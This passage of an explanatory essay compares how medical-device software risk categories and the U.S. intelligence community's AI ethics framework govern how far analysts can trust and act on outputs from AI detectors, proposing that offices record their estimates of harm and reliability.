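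The categories don't include probabilities, so an excellent program and a poor one with the same purpose fall into the same category. This is partly deliberate. The supplement notes that experts don't agree on how to estimate the chance that software will fail, and suggests assuming it will fail and asking how much harm would follow. That is a sensible way to decide how strictly to examine a system, but deciding whether a particular flag is good enough to act on still requires the threshold rule and a measured precision.

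The category also depends on the manufacturer's intended use. If the manufacturer changes the software in a way that alters its stated purpose, the category needs to be reviewed. In Detroit, and reportedly in Gaza, users gave the output a more serious role, so an intelligence version of the grid would have to set the category by actual use.

By September 2026, eight of the 14 regulators in an IMDRF status report (2026) said they followed the 2014 scheme fully. The other six, including those of the United States and Britain, followed it in part. A category doesn't impose legal requirements by itself, and each country still decides what tests a manufacturer must pass.

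### The intelligence community's questions

U.S. intelligence agencies have similar guidance, but it uses questions instead of categories. Their *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) calls for testing "at a level commensurate with foreseeable risks". Staff should decide how explainable a system needs to be for its purpose, and which accuracy measures to use given the harm that false positives and false negatives would do. These are the main inputs to the threshold rule, though the agencies don't combine them into a single rule.

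Several of the framework's questions concern whether a system's track record still applies. Staff should consider whether the data in use have drifted from the training data, how much decline in performance they would accept, and whether an adversary might be disrupting the system. Other questions concern follow-up, such as how the results were independently verified and whether involving an accountable person might introduce new biases. The framework also calls for individual human involvement when AI could contribute to depriving someone of constitutional rights. Many of the people the agencies watch are foreigners abroad, who generally can't claim those rights, so this wording leaves out most of the people a strike might kill.

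A reader may ask an analyst, "How do you know this?" Ben Huebner, an ODNI official, told reporters when the framework came out that a briefer can never reply to a Cabinet member that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us" (C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020)). Huebner is right to rule out that reply, but a briefer relying on an opaque detector can sometimes give a better one, such as "It has been right 98% of the time at airfields like this one, and it tends to fail in snow." This answers the question and is more informative than many analysts' stated confidence.

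The framework has some legal backing. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the federal statute, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, the director's rules on AI must follow ODNI's ethics guidance. The framework's name has changed because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page now lists a "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework". It also lists the White House's 2024 framework under a similar new name, although the president withdrew that policy in June. The listing doesn't bring the policy back into force, but it may confuse staff trying to find out which rules apply.

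The agencies describe their framework as a guide rather than a checklist, and it sets no minimum level of explanation or accuracy for any use. Two offices with the same detector could answer every question in it carefully and still disagree about whether to report what the detector finds. If each office had to write down its estimates of C, M and p, a supervisor could at least see whether they disagreed about how reliable the detector is or about how much harm a mistake would do.
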